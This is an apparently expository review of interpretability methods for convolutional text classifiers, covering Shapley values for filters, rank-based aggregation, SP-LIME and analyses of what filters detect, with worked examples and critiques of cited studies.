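The team scored filters partly because there are far fewer of them than words in the vocabulary. If every word in the vocabulary is a player, the calculation also switches on words that aren't in the review, and these can receive high scores. Scoring filters avoids this problem because a filter's value always comes from an n-gram in the review.

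One review in the study begins "i am extremely pleased with this tv". Four filters selected "extremely pleased", with values of 0.651, 0.399, 0.347 and a smaller fourth value, so this n-gram scores 1.482 in step 4. "Am extremely pleased" scores 1.236 and "extremely pleased with" scores 0.871. Step 5 combines these three and one further n-gram into "am extremely pleased with", which scores 3.749. At least ten of the 150 filters contributed to this phrase.

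Adding the values keeps the total unchanged, and the team reports that it worked better than keeping only the highest value. But merging can join phrases that don't belong together. In the same review, "beautiful colors easy" overlaps with both "beautiful colors" and "easy set up", so praise for the picture and praise for the installation became one phrase with a score of 1.637. Another merged phrase, "good the picture ease of", counts as positive, although its "good" comes from "the speakers are not very good".

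### Sampling 2,348 subsets

A set of 150 filters has about 10⁴⁵ subsets, so KernelSHAP uses a sample of them. Implementations usually draw 2M + 2¹¹ subsets for M features, which gives 2,348 for 150 filters. Each subset requires rerunning only the output layer, which takes 150 multiplications, compared with about 30 million for a full pass through the filters. If averages replace the missing values, all 2,348 runs together take about 1/85 of the arithmetic of one full pass, and the regression takes roughly as much as a full pass. Applying the same rule to the words of a 200-word review would require 2,448 full passes.

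In an appendix, the team measured the share of the total weight in KernelSHAP's regression that the sampled subsets cover. With 1,000 samples, this share fell to 6.6 per cent once there were more than 1,000 features. This is because, under the formula for the weights, the 2,000 subsets that contain or lack exactly one of 1,000 features have the highest weights but make up only 13 per cent of the total, and 1,000 samples cover at most half of them. For 150 filters, the 2,348 subsets with the highest weights cover about 19 per cent of the total weight.

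The team argues that a small sample is enough anyway. In a simulation with ten variables, about 100 of the 1,024 subsets gave estimates close to the true Shapley values, and with 500 the differences were negligible. But the simulated function was a weighted sum, for which the regression finds the exact values from any sample large enough to determine the coefficients, whatever share of the weight the sample covers. The simulation therefore can't show how well sampling works for a non-linear model.

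### An exact formula for a linear output layer

The electronics classifier also computes a weighted sum before it applies the sigmoid. Let w_j be the output weight of filter j, p_j its pooled value for the review, p̄_j its average pooled value over a set of reviews, and b the bias. The score before the sigmoid is

s = b + Σ_j w_j · p_j.

Suppose we know the pooled values only for the filters in a set S and use the averages for the rest. The score is then

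v(S) = b + Σ_(j in S) w_j · p_j + Σ_(j not in S) w_j · p̄_j.

Adding filter j to S changes a single term:

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) = w_j · p_j − w_j · p̄_j = w_j · (p_j − p̄_j).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on S. The filter's marginal contribution is therefore the same in every order, and so is the average over all orders:

φ_j = w_j · (p_j − p̄_j).

KernelSHAP draws the missing values at random from other reviews, which leads to the same formula because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

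Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, state this result for any linear model with independent features. They give b as the base value to which the contributions are added, but this is correct only if Σ_j w_j · p̄_j is zero. In general, the base value is b + Σ_j w_j · p̄_j, the score with every filter at its average.

The formula makes sampling unnecessary for the score before the sigmoid. Sampling is still useful for the probability, because the slope of the sigmoid depends on all the other filters. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that exact Shapley values are intractable in general in this case. The formula also does not cover networks with hidden layers between pooling and output.

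The Wells Fargo team seems to have sampled unnecessarily. A probability can't change by more than 1, so its Shapley values can't exceed 1, but in one of the team's examples a single filter gives "no problems" a value of 1.192. The values must therefore be on another scale, most likely that of the score before the sigmoid. If so, once the averages were known, 150 subtractions and 150 multiplications per review would have given the exact values.

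### Credit for the winning n-gram

Step 3 takes the winning n-gram as given, so in the five-word example "excellent" gets all the credit and "great" gets none, as with relevance propagation. The method gives the same result whether the next-best n-gram scores almost as high or the review contains no other praise.

One could also divide each filter's value among the competing n-grams. Lundberg and Lee describe Max SHAP, an algorithm that computes the Shapley values of a maximum over M inputs in about M² steps instead of M · 2^M. For filters of width one, this gives the same values as the exact method described earlier. But for wider filters, neighbouring n-grams share words, so removing one n-gram while keeping the next doesn't correspond to any change in the text.

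The formula also shows that the scores are relative to the average review. Suppose the toy filter's average pooled value is 2.5. In a review whose only praise is "great", the pooled value is 2, so "great" gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and counts as evidence against the positive category, even though deleting it would lower the output from 2 to 0. The negative score correctly reflects that the review is less enthusiastic than average, but it doesn't measure the effect of the word.

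The reverse happens with filters that have negative weights. If such a filter finds only a weak match, its pooled value is below average and its Shapley value is positive. The n-gram that produced the weak match gets that credit. This may be why "complained" gets +0.289 and "a bedroom" +0.296 in one of the published explanations, but the paper doesn't list the weights needed to check this. Because the team wanted to avoid scoring words that aren't in the review, its method gives the credit for a missing complaint to some unrelated phrase that is.

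KernelSHAP has another problem when the output isn't linear. It combines the pooled values as if they were independent, but several filters often respond to the same phrase. It may therefore test a combination that no text could produce, in which one filter responds to "extremely pleased" and a near-duplicate filter does not. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can work poorly in some applications.

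### From scores to ranks

The usual way to combine Shapley values across texts is to average their absolute values for each feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes that practitioners then tend to discard the features with small averages, and examines when this is safe. For a filter under a linear output layer, the average is

|w_j| · average of |p_j − p̄_j|.

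This is also the average change in the score from fixing the filter's output at p̄_j, so a small value is a good reason to discard the filter. Computing it for all filters takes one run of the classifier per review, which is already needed to test the classifier.

Zhao and colleagues considered summed absolute scores unreliable for ranking n-grams. An n-gram with a very high score in one review can rank above n-grams that matter regularly, even if it scores low in other reviews or doesn't occur in them.

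They use ranks instead. In each review, they rank the n-grams by score after removing exact duplicates and keep the top k. If an n-gram reached the top k in m reviews, with ranks r₁ to r_m, its global score is

[s(r₁) + … + s(r_m)] / (m + k).

The inverse rank average uses s(r) = 1/r, and the uniform rank average uses s(r) = (k + 1 − r)/k. For an n-gram with the ranks {1, 1, 1, 2, 2} and k = 5, the inverse rank average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/10 = 0.40, and the uniform rank average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/10 = 0.46. The k in the denominator penalises rare n-grams. An n-gram ranked first in its only review scores 1/6, while one ranked first in 45 reviews scores 0.9.

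The top positive n-grams by the uniform rank average were "easy" (0.836), "very pleased with" (0.740) and "no problems" (0.727), and the top negative ones were "poor" (0.757), "waste" (0.754) and "terrible" (0.733). "The problem" was also among the ten most negative, and a list of single words could hardly show its contrast with "no problems". The team judged the ranking by how sensible it looked and didn't test it by deleting the n-grams.

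Ranks make reviews comparable even when one review's scores are much larger than another's, but they discard the size of the scores. The highest-ranked n-gram in a lukewarm review counts as much as a top-ranked "am extremely pleased" in another. Also, m includes only the reviews in which the n-gram reached the top k. If the ranks are the same, an n-gram that does so in 45 of 50 occurrences gets the same score as one that does so in 45 of 5,000.

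### Choosing texts to read

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users a few well-chosen explanations instead of a ranking. Their method, SP-LIME, starts with a table W that has a row for each text and a column for each word, filled with the absolute LIME scores. The importance of word j is

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij).

The user sets how many texts they are willing to read. SP-LIME looks for the set of that size with the greatest coverage, meaning the total importance of all words that appear in at least one of the chosen explanations. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the program adds one text at a time, choosing whichever increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage.

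Suppose LIME explains three reviews with {great, easy}, {great} and {refund}, and the user will read two. If "great" and "easy" are together more important than "refund", the program chooses the first review. It then chooses the third, because the second would add no new word.

In a test with 100 people per setting, participants compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on header words with a cleaned-up version. The cleaned-up version was less accurate on the newsgroup test data (88.6 per cent against 94.0) but more accurate on a new set of web pages (69.0 per cent against 57.3). After seeing explanations for up to six posts, most participants identified the better classifier, more often when the posts were selected by SP-LIME than at random. With random selection, 75 per cent succeeded, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

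This result is better than that of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, who found no method that reliably helped people choose between two CNNs. But their participants judged one text at a time, and the fault in the newsgroup classifier is easy to recognise once "Posting" and "Host" appear in an explanation. According to the survey, the main drawback of SP-LIME is that it needs a LIME explanation for every text before it can choose a few. For 25,000 reviews at 5,000 runs each, that is 125 million model evaluations.

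### Frequent words and rare words

SP-LIME's importance formula also ranks words, but van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) object in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* that summing scores across texts favours common words. If "the" scores 0.01 in each of 1,000 texts and "refund" scores 0.4 in each of 20, the sums are 10 and 8, so "the" ranks higher. The formula then takes the square root of each sum, which doesn't change the order.

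They propose two alternatives. One divides the sum by the number of texts in which the word has a score, which gives "refund" 0.4 and "the" 0.01. The other reduces a word's importance if its scores are spread evenly over the categories. It measures the spread by the entropy

H_j = −Σ_c p_cj · log p_cj,

where p_cj is category c's share of the word's importance, and multiplies I_j by a factor that falls from 1 at the lowest entropy found for any word to 0 at the highest.

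The team tested the rankings on a recurrent network that classified sentences as positive or negative, and on a CNN with three convolutional layers that classified texts from 20 newsgroups. They deleted words from every text in the order of the global ranking and measured how far the probability of the predicted category fell. On both tasks, SP-LIME's importance did only slightly better than a random order, while averaging and the entropy version did clearly better. Averaging was slightly ahead on the two-category task, and the entropy version was ahead on the newsgroups. A word that matters for only one of the 20 categories has a low average because it also occurs in texts from other categories.

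Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, reached a different result. They applied Anchors to transformers and a logistic regression, then combined the explanations by counting how often each word was an anchor. In their deletion test, averaging did worst, while the square-root formula did about as well as their own method. The two studies differ in their explanation methods and models, and also, importantly, in their deletion tests. Mor and colleagues deleted only the 20 highest-ranked words for each category and left texts without any of them unchanged. Averaging puts rare words such as "narrower" and "mouths" at the top, so deleting them affects few texts. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from every text, so their test measures the order of the entire vocabulary. Averaging may therefore be suitable for ranking the words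 within a text but not for a short list.

Mor and colleagues' own formula is meant to avoid both biases. In the version they tested, a word's score is twice its share of all anchor occurrences minus its share of all other occurrences. "The" drops in the ranking because it has a large share of both. A word that occurs once scores near zero because its share of either is tiny. For toy reviews, the top words included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", though "not", "but" and "it" remained.

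Their main concern was running time. Anchors took almost two days for 10,000 documents, and still more than an hour after they improved the code. They then made it up to 30 times faster by skipping words that could no longer reach the top 20, ignoring rare words and accepting less certainty about each anchor. About 80 per cent of the top 20 stayed the same. A different local method can shorten the running time even more. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) reports 50 minutes for 1,000 explanations with gradient times input and an estimated 80 hours with LIME. The speed of gradient times input made it practical to combine hundreds of thousands of explanations.

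### What a ranked list leaves out

A ranking by size doesn't show whether a feature counts for or against a category, or how certain its position is. *φ-Table* (2025) criticises standard reports of global Shapley values for omitting this direction and uncertainty, as well as how closely the values fit the model and how stable they are. For filters, the direction is easy to add because the sign of w_j in the formula gives it.

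Context is harder to include. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) compares a single global word list with separate lists for different dialogue acts (what the speaker is doing in a given turn). For all datasets and categories tested, deleting words from the separate lists changed the predictions more than deleting words from the global list. A bank could likewise make separate lists for complaints and enquiries without extra model evaluations.

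A ranked list of n-grams also leaves out how they interact. "Excellent" and "great" could both rank high for the toy classifier because each was the only praise in some reviews. A reader would then expect a review with both words to score higher than one with "excellent" alone, but both reviews score 3. With a linear output layer, filters don't interact in the score before the sigmoid, but n-grams still compete within each filter.

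Even a correct list may explain little about a particular text, because most of its entries don't occur there. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes the same problem for features learned inside a neural network. Features with high global scores are often inactive in a given sentence, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. The paper warns that global rankings therefore look worse than local ones in tests on single sentences, which doesn't prove that their order is wrong.

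Finally, a list contains only phrases from the texts used to build it, and readers can't safely extend it to similar phrases. When Mor and colleagues added the sentence "People should support others more" to tweets about the coronavirus that weren't positive, a transformer classifier's accuracy dropped by 62 per cent. When they used the near-synonym "back" instead of "support", accuracy dropped by 1 per cent. A text CNN with fixed word vectors may treat near-synonyms more alike, because its filters give similar scores to words with similar vectors, but readers can't tell from a list of n-grams how far that similarity extends.

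### Listing the linear models inside the network

*Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) discusses combining several local models into a nearly global one. This is a compromise between a single simple model that misses details and local models that each cover one prediction. A network with ReLU units already contains a collection of local models, with one linear function of the pooled values for each pattern of active hidden units.

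The Wells Fargo researchers used this in a later model. In *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained a network with 150 filters and a hidden layer of 30 units on 20,000 Yelp reviews. Thirty units allow about a billion patterns, but the trained network had only 621 linear models. It classified 90.7 per cent of 10,000 test reviews correctly.

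That is too many models to read, so they added a penalty on the weights during training. A small penalty reduced the number to 25, and a larger one to six, with an accuracy of 90.67 per cent. This goes beyond post-hoc explanation, because the penalty changes the classifier itself. Three of the six linear models applied to only one test review each:

| Linear model | Test reviews | Share of positive reviews | Accuracy on its own reviews | Accuracy on all reviews |
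|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,755 | 43.5% | 81.9% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 2,957 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 2,285 | 0.9% | 99.0% | 81.2% |

Models 2 and 3 handle clearly positive and clearly negative reviews, and model 1 handles the rest. Model 1 alone was as accurate on all the reviews as the whole network, so the other five models did not improve accuracy.

The team then merged the models by grouping neighbouring ones with similar weights, attaching small groups to larger ones and fitting new linear models to the merged groups, which left only one model. As a check, they trained a classifier with the same filters and no hidden layer, and it reached 90.84 per cent accuracy. The hidden layer had made the network harder to explain without making it more accurate, at least on this dataset.

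Removing the hidden layer also allows the exact formula for Shapley values to be used, because the classifier is then a single linear model in which filter j always contributes w_j · (p_j − p̄_j). With a hidden layer, the classifier consists of several linear models, and replacing some pooled values with their averages can switch hidden units on or off, so a filter's contribution depends on the other filters.

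However, the single model is linear in the pooled values, not in the words, because max-pooling still selects different n-grams in every review. The 2021 paper also ranks filters by weight alone, which ignores how much their pooled values vary. In model 1, the filter with the largest positive weight selected "seasonal", "night", "week", "evening" and "specials" in the five reviews with the highest predicted scores. The weight shows that a strong match for this filter raises the predicted score, but not which other words would match it strongly.

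## What each filter detects: an analysis of sentiment classifiers

Jacovi and colleagues described each filter once for a whole collection of texts, using the n-grams it scores highly. They trained classifiers on three sets of positive and negative reviews: about 10,000 sentences from film reviews (MR), 200,000 reviews of electronics (Elec) and 560,000 reviews of businesses (Yelp). The networks had 50-dimensional word vectors, 10 or 50 filters that were each two to four words wide, and a single linear output layer.

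The finished summary of a filter gives the category it supports and the score above which a match is informative. It also lists the kinds of phrase the filter responds to and similar phrases it rejects.

### Winners by default

Max-pooling always selects the n-gram that scores highest on a filter, even when the text contains nothing the filter responds to. Jacovi and colleagues call n-grams selected in that case accidental and look for a threshold that separates them from deliberate ones.

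They first assign filter j to the category with the largest output weight, c_j = argmax_k W_kj. They then run the classifier over a collection of texts and record, for each text, the filter's pooled value p_j and the network's prediction. The purity of a threshold t is

purity(j, t) = (texts with p_j ≥ t and prediction c_j) / (texts with p_j ≥ t).

The filter's threshold is the lowest t with a purity of at least 0.75. Suppose a positive filter has pooled values of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in six texts, and the network classifies the texts with values 6, 5 and 3 as positive. The purity is 1 at a threshold of 5, 2/3 at 4, 3/4 at 3 and 3/5 at 2, so the threshold is 3.

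To test the thresholds, the team set every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. On MR, this removed about 44 per cent of the values, and accuracy rose slightly. The results on Elec were similar. One MR filter lost 99.99 per cent of its values, leaving about one for every 10,000 sentences. Even a useless filter can get a threshold if its highest-scoring text happens to belong to the right category, because the purity at that score is then 1. The summary therefore also needs to include the filter's coverage, the share of values that pass the threshold.

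*Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a report on the workshop where the study appeared, overstates the finding when it says that activations below a certain value don't affect the prediction. The output layer adds up all pooled values, large and small, and accuracy rose when the team removed the small ones, so some predictions must have changed. Accuracy also doesn't measure how many predictions stay the same, which is the figure that matters for an explanation. The paper doesn't report a comparison with removing 44 per cent of the values at random, which would show how much of the result comes from redundancy among the filters.

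A purity of 0.75 also means different things in different networks. A filter unrelated to the prediction reaches a purity of 0.5 with two equally common categories and 0.05 with 20. Jacovi and colleagues add that when a network has more filters, each one agrees less with the final decision, so requiring the same purity discards more n-grams. They recommend using training or validation data to choose the required purity.

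In the five-word example, the toy filter's pooled value can only be 0, 2 or 3, and the text is positive whenever that value is 2 or 3. If fewer than three quarters of the texts are positive, the threshold is 2, and both "great" and "excellent" pass. The summary of the filter therefore includes "great", which explanations based on the winning n-gram leave out. An explanation of this text alone would still show only "excellent", because the team checks only winning n-grams against the threshold. A program could also check the losing n-grams, since the forward pass has already scored them.

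### Why lists of top words mislead

An n-gram's score is the sum of its words' contributions, as in relevance propagation. Jacovi and colleagues call the part of a filter that is applied to the first, second or third word a slot, and the word's contribution its slot activation. For example, one Elec filter gives the words in "poorly designed junk" activations of 5.47, 0.97 and 0.87, which add up to 7.31.

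This suggests a simple way to describe a filter, which is to list the words with the highest activation in each slot. It doesn't require any texts, only the vocabulary. Combining the top words also gives the highest-scoring n-gram that is possible at all, without trying every combination. But the result is usually a phrase that nobody writes:

| Top n-gram in the Elec reviews | Score | Top word for each slot | Score |
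|---|---|---|---|
| poorly designed junk | 7.31 | poorly, displaying, landfill | 10.28 |
| still working perfect | 6.42 | saves, delight, invaluable | 9.00 |
| absolutely gorgeous . | 5.36 | complain, gorgeous, expect | 7.63 |
| a mediocre product | 6.91 | began, mediocre, product | 8.42 |

Across all filters in the Elec model, the best n-gram that occurs in the reviews scores an average of 2.5 points, or 30 per cent, less than the best possible n-gram. N-grams that occur in the reviews almost never have high activations in all their slots.

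Many of the top words have high activations for no good reason. In the filter that responds to "still working perfect", the word "crt" has the second-highest activation in the first slot. N-grams that begin with "crt" rarely contain other high-scoring words, so they rarely win. Training changes a filter only through the n-grams that win, so it doesn't correct the high activation of "crt", which Jacovi and colleagues consider essentially random. In the third slot, "cm" has an activation of 3.61, almost the same as "perfect" with 3.62. Of the filter's 21 top words, seven per slot, only four ("works", "holding", "invaluable" and "perfect") fill the same slot in one of its seven highest-scoring natural n-grams.

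*Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules* (2019) used lists of this kind to turn filters into rules. It tried two readings of a wide filter, one requiring a listed word in every slot and the other requiring one in at least one slot. The two performed almost equally well, and the paper concludes that neither is entirely correct. This is because a filter adds up its slot activations, so one very high activation can make up for two low ones, but a moderately high one may need support from its neighbours.

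Marzban and Crick (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, give each word a single importance score for the whole model. They multiply each entry of the word's vector by the matching entry at every position in every filter, then add up the absolute values of the products. Their network classifies IMDB film reviews and has 32 filters of width five in its first layer. A new network trained on only the top-scoring 5 per cent of the vocabulary (1,169 words) reached 82.53 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.19 per cent for all words. Training on only the top 1 per cent gave 78.16 per cent.

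This shows that a small vocabulary is enough for the task, but it reveals little about the filters. Because the formula takes absolute values, it reduces to a weighted sum of the sizes of the word vector's entries, so two words with exactly opposite vectors get the same importance, even if one is praise and the other criticism. The chosen words did about 20 percentage points better than an equal number of random ones, but words drawn at random from a vocabulary are mostly rare. The most frequent 5 per cent of words would have been a fairer comparison.

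Someone could also exploit the gap between natural and possible n-grams by inserting a few odd phrases into a review, which could push filters far above their usual range and change the prediction. Jacovi and colleagues mention this possibility but leave testing it to future work.

### Several patterns in one filter

To find out what kinds of phrase a filter responds to, the team takes all natural n-grams above the filter's threshold and groups them by their slot activations. A three-word n-gram becomes a point with three coordinates. The grouping method, mean shift, repeatedly moves each point to the average of the points around it, so the points gather where the data are densest. Points that end up in the same place form a cluster. The user has to choose how far away a neighbouring point can be, but not the number of clusters.

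One filter from the Yelp model had two clusters:

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of cluster 1 (83% of the n-grams)** | 0.75 | 1.97 | 2.79 |
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 |
| also well worth | 1.83 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| **Average of cluster 2 (17%)** | 2.87 | 2.17 | 0.12 |
| go wrong pairing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.65 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 |

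In the larger cluster, each phrase has an intensifying adverb before a word of praise. Phrases in the smaller cluster begin with words like "go wrong", although the filter supports the positive category. In the Yelp reviews, "go wrong" nearly always follows "can't" or "won't". The filter is only three words wide, so in "can't go wrong when" it can score "go wrong when" without the negation.

A list of the filter's highest-scoring n-grams could easily leave out this second pattern. "Was super intriguing" scores 10.01 and "go wrong when" only 7.69, so phrases like the first may fill the list. The clusters also show that the filter would probably wrongly count "go wrong when" as praise in a complaint such as "things go wrong when the manager is away".

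The clusters depend only on which slots contribute to the score, not on the words' meanings, so unrelated phrases end up in the same cluster if their activations have the same profile. For a filter of width one, clustering can only separate higher scores from lower ones, so "great" and "refund" would share a cluster if they scored the same.

### Phrases a filter rejects

Some slots are low in most high-scoring n-grams because their role is to keep certain words out. To find these words, Jacovi and colleagues take the top n-grams of each cluster and look for natural n-grams that differ in one word but score below the threshold. They call these negative n-grams. An Elec filter provides an example:

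| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is not good | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |

The scores differ by 7.72. Losing "surprisingly" accounts for 4.32 of the difference, and the penalty for "not" accounts for 3.40. The phrase would score 5.10 with a neutral word in the middle.

To test whether a penalty is what keeps an n-gram below the threshold, the team removes the negative activation and checks whether the remaining score would pass. The paper doesn't give this filter's threshold, but it must be above 4.66, the score of the rejected n-gram "not very satisfied". "Is not good" therefore meets the test only if the threshold is between 4.66 and 5.10. "'m really not" contains "not" but fails the test, because it scores 1.96, or 4.45 without its penalty. It has no word like "pleased" in the last slot.

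The test also picks up phrases without negation. "Is extremely limited" scores 2.74, or 5.54 without the penalty for "limited", so this phrase passes the test whenever "is not good" does.

"Not" has a negative activation in every slot of this filter: −2.60 in the first, −3.40 in the second and −2.49 in the third. Because the filter only adds up activations, "not" in a given slot lowers the total by the same amount whatever the other words are, so it can't raise the total when it comes before "bad". For the network to classify "not bad" as praise, another filter has to respond to that phrase.

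A rejected phrase also doesn't count as evidence against the category. When "is not good" scores low, the positive filter contributes the score of a higher-scoring n-gram instead. The review is classified as negative only if other filters detect n-grams that count against it.

### How much word order matters

Two experiments suggest that the classifier doesn't rely heavily on word order, which is the condition under which slot patterns would matter most. Madasu and Rao (2019), in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, trained text CNNs on film-review sentences with the words in either the correct or random order. Accuracy with seven-word filters and correctly ordered sentences was about the same as with single-word filters and shuffled sentences. The difference in accuracy between correct and random order shrank as the filters got wider.

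Marzban and Crick changed the filters instead of the texts. They copied the first layer of a trained network, shuffled the weights within each filter, froze that layer and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell from 83.19 to 81.37 per cent. It fell to 78.45 per cent when they shuffled the weights across all filters, and to 67.93 per cent when they used a random first layer. Because the later layers could adapt to the new order, these results measure how well a retrained network can do without the original order, not how much the original network used it.

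Both results are averages, and negation affects only some of the texts. A network can lose little accuracy when word order is removed and still need word order to distinguish "is surprisingly good" from "is not good at all, surprisingly". But for many filters, a reader may learn more from which words score highly in natural n-grams than from the exact slots those words fill.

### Work done once and work done for each text

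Computing the thresholds takes one pass of the classifier over a collection of texts. Computing the slot activations takes one dot product for every combination of vocabulary word, slot and filter. For a vocabulary of 20,000 words, this is about as much arithmetic as running the filters over a 20,000-word text.

Clustering probably takes more computation than either. The paper gives no running times, so the figures here are rough estimates for a network with 50 filters of width three. Scoring the MR sentences takes about 1.4 billion multiplications. If 56 per cent of the winning n-grams pass their thresholds, each filter has about 6,000 to cluster. A simple version of mean shift compares every n-gram with every other in each round. Ten rounds for all filters therefore take about 54 billion multiplications, nearly 40 times as many as scoring the sentences and about as many as 80 LIME explanations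 with 5,000 runs each.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of n-grams. Yelp has more than 50 times as many reviews as MR has sentences, so clustering all its winning n-grams this way would take over 2,700 times as many comparisons. Merging repeated n-grams or clustering a sample avoids most of this work.

Explaining a text then takes one model evaluation, one threshold comparison per filter, and the slot activations of the n-grams that pass. The survey *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise classes tracing filters back to n-grams, along with LRP and DeepLIFT, as needing little computation.

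The thresholds make these explanations shorter. In one example, a model with ten filters classifies a negative review that includes "lights did n't work overall a bad product". Only three of the ten winning n-grams pass, all from negative filters: "did n't work" (4.83), "a bad product" (3.95) and "sucked was not" (2.89). Each filter has its own threshold, so "work overall a" doesn't pass with 3.59 for a positive filter, although "sucked was not" passes with less. Dropping "work overall a" makes the explanation clearer, but its score was still part of the sum that decided the category.

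Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019) object in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling* that the filter analysis doesn't connect input words with n-gram features. Slot activations do make this connection, but they leave out the output weights. Cheng and colleagues include those weights, much as relevance propagation does.

### How much of the model the summary covers

The summary is more global than any word score, but it still depends on the collection of texts, the output layer and how the thresholds are set.

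Purity measures correlation with the network's prediction, not influence on it. Suppose a filter responds to "refund" but has an output weight close to zero. If the network classifies most texts containing "refund" as negative because of other filters, this filter has high purity, although removing it would change almost nothing. The formula for the bank's filters, which multiplies the output weight by how much the pooled value varies, would reveal this with almost no extra computation. A useful summary should include both purity and this product.

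Assigning each filter to one category works well with two categories, but with more it can hide the filter's main effect. For example, a filter with output weights of 0.1, 0 and −3 for three categories belongs to the first by the team's rule, but it mainly lowers the third's score. If the network has hidden layers between pooling and output, no single weight connects a filter to a category.

Like the bank's ranking, the summary contains only phrases from the collection. A filter trained on restaurant reviews may respond strongly to a hotel-review phrase that appears in no cluster. The phrase's slot activations are easy to compute once someone thinks of it, but a reader of the summary would have no reason to look for it.

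A full summary is also long. With 50 filters, two clusters per filter, five n-grams per cluster and three negative n-grams for each of those, it contains 2,000 phrases. For Kim's 300 filters, it would contain 12,000. Even someone who read them all would learn only about individual filters, not which ones tend to respond together or outweigh each other.

### Pooling the second-highest score

Madasu and Rao question whether a high score indicates importance. In a network based on Kim's, they had the pooling layer keep each filter's n-th highest score instead of the highest. If higher scores were more important, accuracy should fall as n grows. On five datasets, including film reviews and questions sorted by type, accuracy rose and fell without a pattern. They conclude that the size of a score has no apparent relation to its importance for the task.

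This result need not conflict with Jacovi and colleagues' finding that high pooled values are informative and low ones mostly aren't, because the two studies make different comparisons. Jacovi and colleagues' thresholds compare one filter's winning scores across texts, such as a 6 in one review and a 1 in another. Madasu and Rao compare scores within a text, where the winner might have 6 and the runner-up 5.5.

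The window with the second-highest score often contains the same evidence as the one with the highest, because neighbouring windows overlap and long reviews repeat their praise. In the five-word example, the second-highest score is 2, from "great", so the text stays positive when that score replaces the highest. In "excellent plot and dull cast", the second-highest score is 0 and the text becomes negative. So if the network stays as it is, the change should do the most harm in short texts with a single piece of evidence.

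The paper doesn't say whether the network was retrained for each n, which affects how to interpret the result. A network trained with the second-highest score can learn filters for which that score is informative, so its accuracy is not evidence about filters trained with the maximum. If the network was not retrained, the result is more surprising, because the output layer received values it had never been fitted to. The paper also mentions no repeated training runs, so part of the variation may be due to chance.

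The two results therefore don't conflict as they stand, but Madasu and Rao's conclusion goes beyond what their experiment can support. A direct test would keep a trained network fixed, replace each filter's highest score with its second-highest, and count how many predictions change. If Jacovi and colleagues are right, replacing values above the thresholds should change more predictions than replacing values below them.

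Madasu and Rao also examined which words max-pooling selected in misclassified sentences, using filters of width one. In "it is also stupider", nearly a majority of the filters selected "is", although it carries no sentiment. They take this as a sign that max-pooling selects words arbitrarily. But "is" could equally be an accidental winner. If few filters respond to "stupider", max-pooling still has to select a word for each of the others. Thresholds would show how many of the selections of "is" matter.

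### Deeper networks

Part of the filter analysis carries over to text CNNs with several convolutional layers. Jacovi and colleagues point out that their findings on thresholds apply to any network with max-pooling over the whole text. A filter in the last layer still produces one pooled value per text, and if the output layer is linear, the filter's category and purity are just as easy to compute.

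Slot activations don't carry over to a second layer, because its filters receive the first layer's outputs instead of word vectors. Each of these outputs depends on several words and has passed through ReLU, so a second-layer score is no longer a sum with one term per word. The score also depends on more text. Marzban and Crick's network has two layers of filters of width five, with pooling between them that halves the number of positions, so each second-layer score depends on 14 consecutive words. Few 14-word sequences occur twice in a collection, and fewer still have a natural counterpart that differs in a single word, so the search for negative n-grams would find almost nothing. Marzban and Crick analysed only the first layer's filters.

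The closest recent work on text CNNs explains texts instead of filters. *Multichannel Convolutional Transformer and Intertextuality* (Vanni, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2024) trains three CNNs on the words, their dictionary forms and their parts of speech, then adds an attention layer that relates distant words to each other. The model identified which of seven Latin poets wrote a ten-word passage with 86.95 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.06 per cent for a CNN on the words alone. Vanni, Mahmoudi and colleagues score words with a form of class activation mapping. They rejected deconvolution, which runs the filters in reverse, because it adds operations and only approximates the features. *Corpus-driven analysis using Convolutional Neural Networks with Multi-Head Attention* (2025) applies the same model to French political speech about immigration.

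Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, come closer to describing single units, but in a recurrent network. They analysed how the 64 units in its last hidden layer responded to news articles in four categories. For each unit, they collected the articles that activated it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum and used the typical words in those articles to derive labels such as "software, code, internet". They then had GPT-4 write new sentences with and without these concepts. Of the 53 units with usable labels, 25 responded to at least 80 per cent of the matching sentences in both rounds of testing.

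Testing on newly written sentences would also improve the filter summaries, which Jacovi and colleagues illustrate only with n-grams from their own data. But the labels are coarse. Seven of the 25 units share the label "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad", and most labels do little more than restate one of the four news categories.

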